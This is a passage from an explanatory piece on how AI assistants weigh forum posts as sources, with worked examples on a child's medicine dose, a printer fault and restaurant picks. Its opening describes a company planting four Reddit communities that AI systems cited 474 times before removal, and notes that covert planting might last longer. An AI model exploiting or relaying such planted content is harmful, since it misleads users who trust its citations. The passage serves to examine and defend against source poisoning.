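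OtterlyAI, a marketing company that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and supplied the engagement itself. Tousseyn (2026) writes in the company's account, *Reddit GEO in 2026*, that Reddit removed all four communities and their 240 posts for content manipulation. By then, AI systems had cited them 474 times. This is evidence that Reddit enforces its rules, but also that planted communities can reach assistants before Reddit removes them. OtterlyAI had published its method, so communities planted by a more secretive company might have lasted longer.

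Reddit still depends heavily on its users to remove rule-breaking content, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). AI companies could support that work by checking whether each cited post is still online just before showing an answer. A deleted post isn't necessarily false, but the assistant should at least look for another source. Sites could also give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, though many posts would never get enough ratings.

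### A dose, a bug and a restaurant

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a four-year-old. The assistant should take the dose only from the product leaflet or a health agency, and check that it applies to the child's weight and the strength of the medicine. Other parents' posts can't improve on that dose, and a wrong one could cause serious harm. If the search finds no official page, the assistant should say so and direct the parent to a pharmacist rather than use a forum post. It could still use a parenting forum for tips on getting a child to swallow the medicine, as long as it says the tips came from there and the leaflet doesn't advise against them.

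Someone else's printer has produced blank pages since this morning's update. Here the assistant should search forums and the manufacturer's support page straight away. It should favour today's posts and open the full threads to read the replies. It might then write: "Five owners of this model have reported blank pages since 8 a.m. Two say that reinstalling the previous driver helped, and one says it didn't. The manufacturer hasn't confirmed a fault." This answer counts owners instead of posts and doesn't treat the update as the proven cause. The assistant should suggest the fix that is easiest to undo and warn against any that switches off a security check. If the user asks again that evening, it should search again, because the manufacturer may have replied.

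A local forum is a good place to find restaurants to consider. The assistant should confirm elsewhere that each one exists and is open that night, then look for detailed accounts from several people who don't seem to be repeating one another. It should also say whose opinions it is reporting, for example that regulars on a city's food forum like the cooking but two recent posts complain about the wait. These checks should keep out an invented restaurant such as Sol Azteca. They may not catch an owner who has written three convincing reviews of a real restaurant under different names, but blocking the forum would also exclude reviews from real customers.
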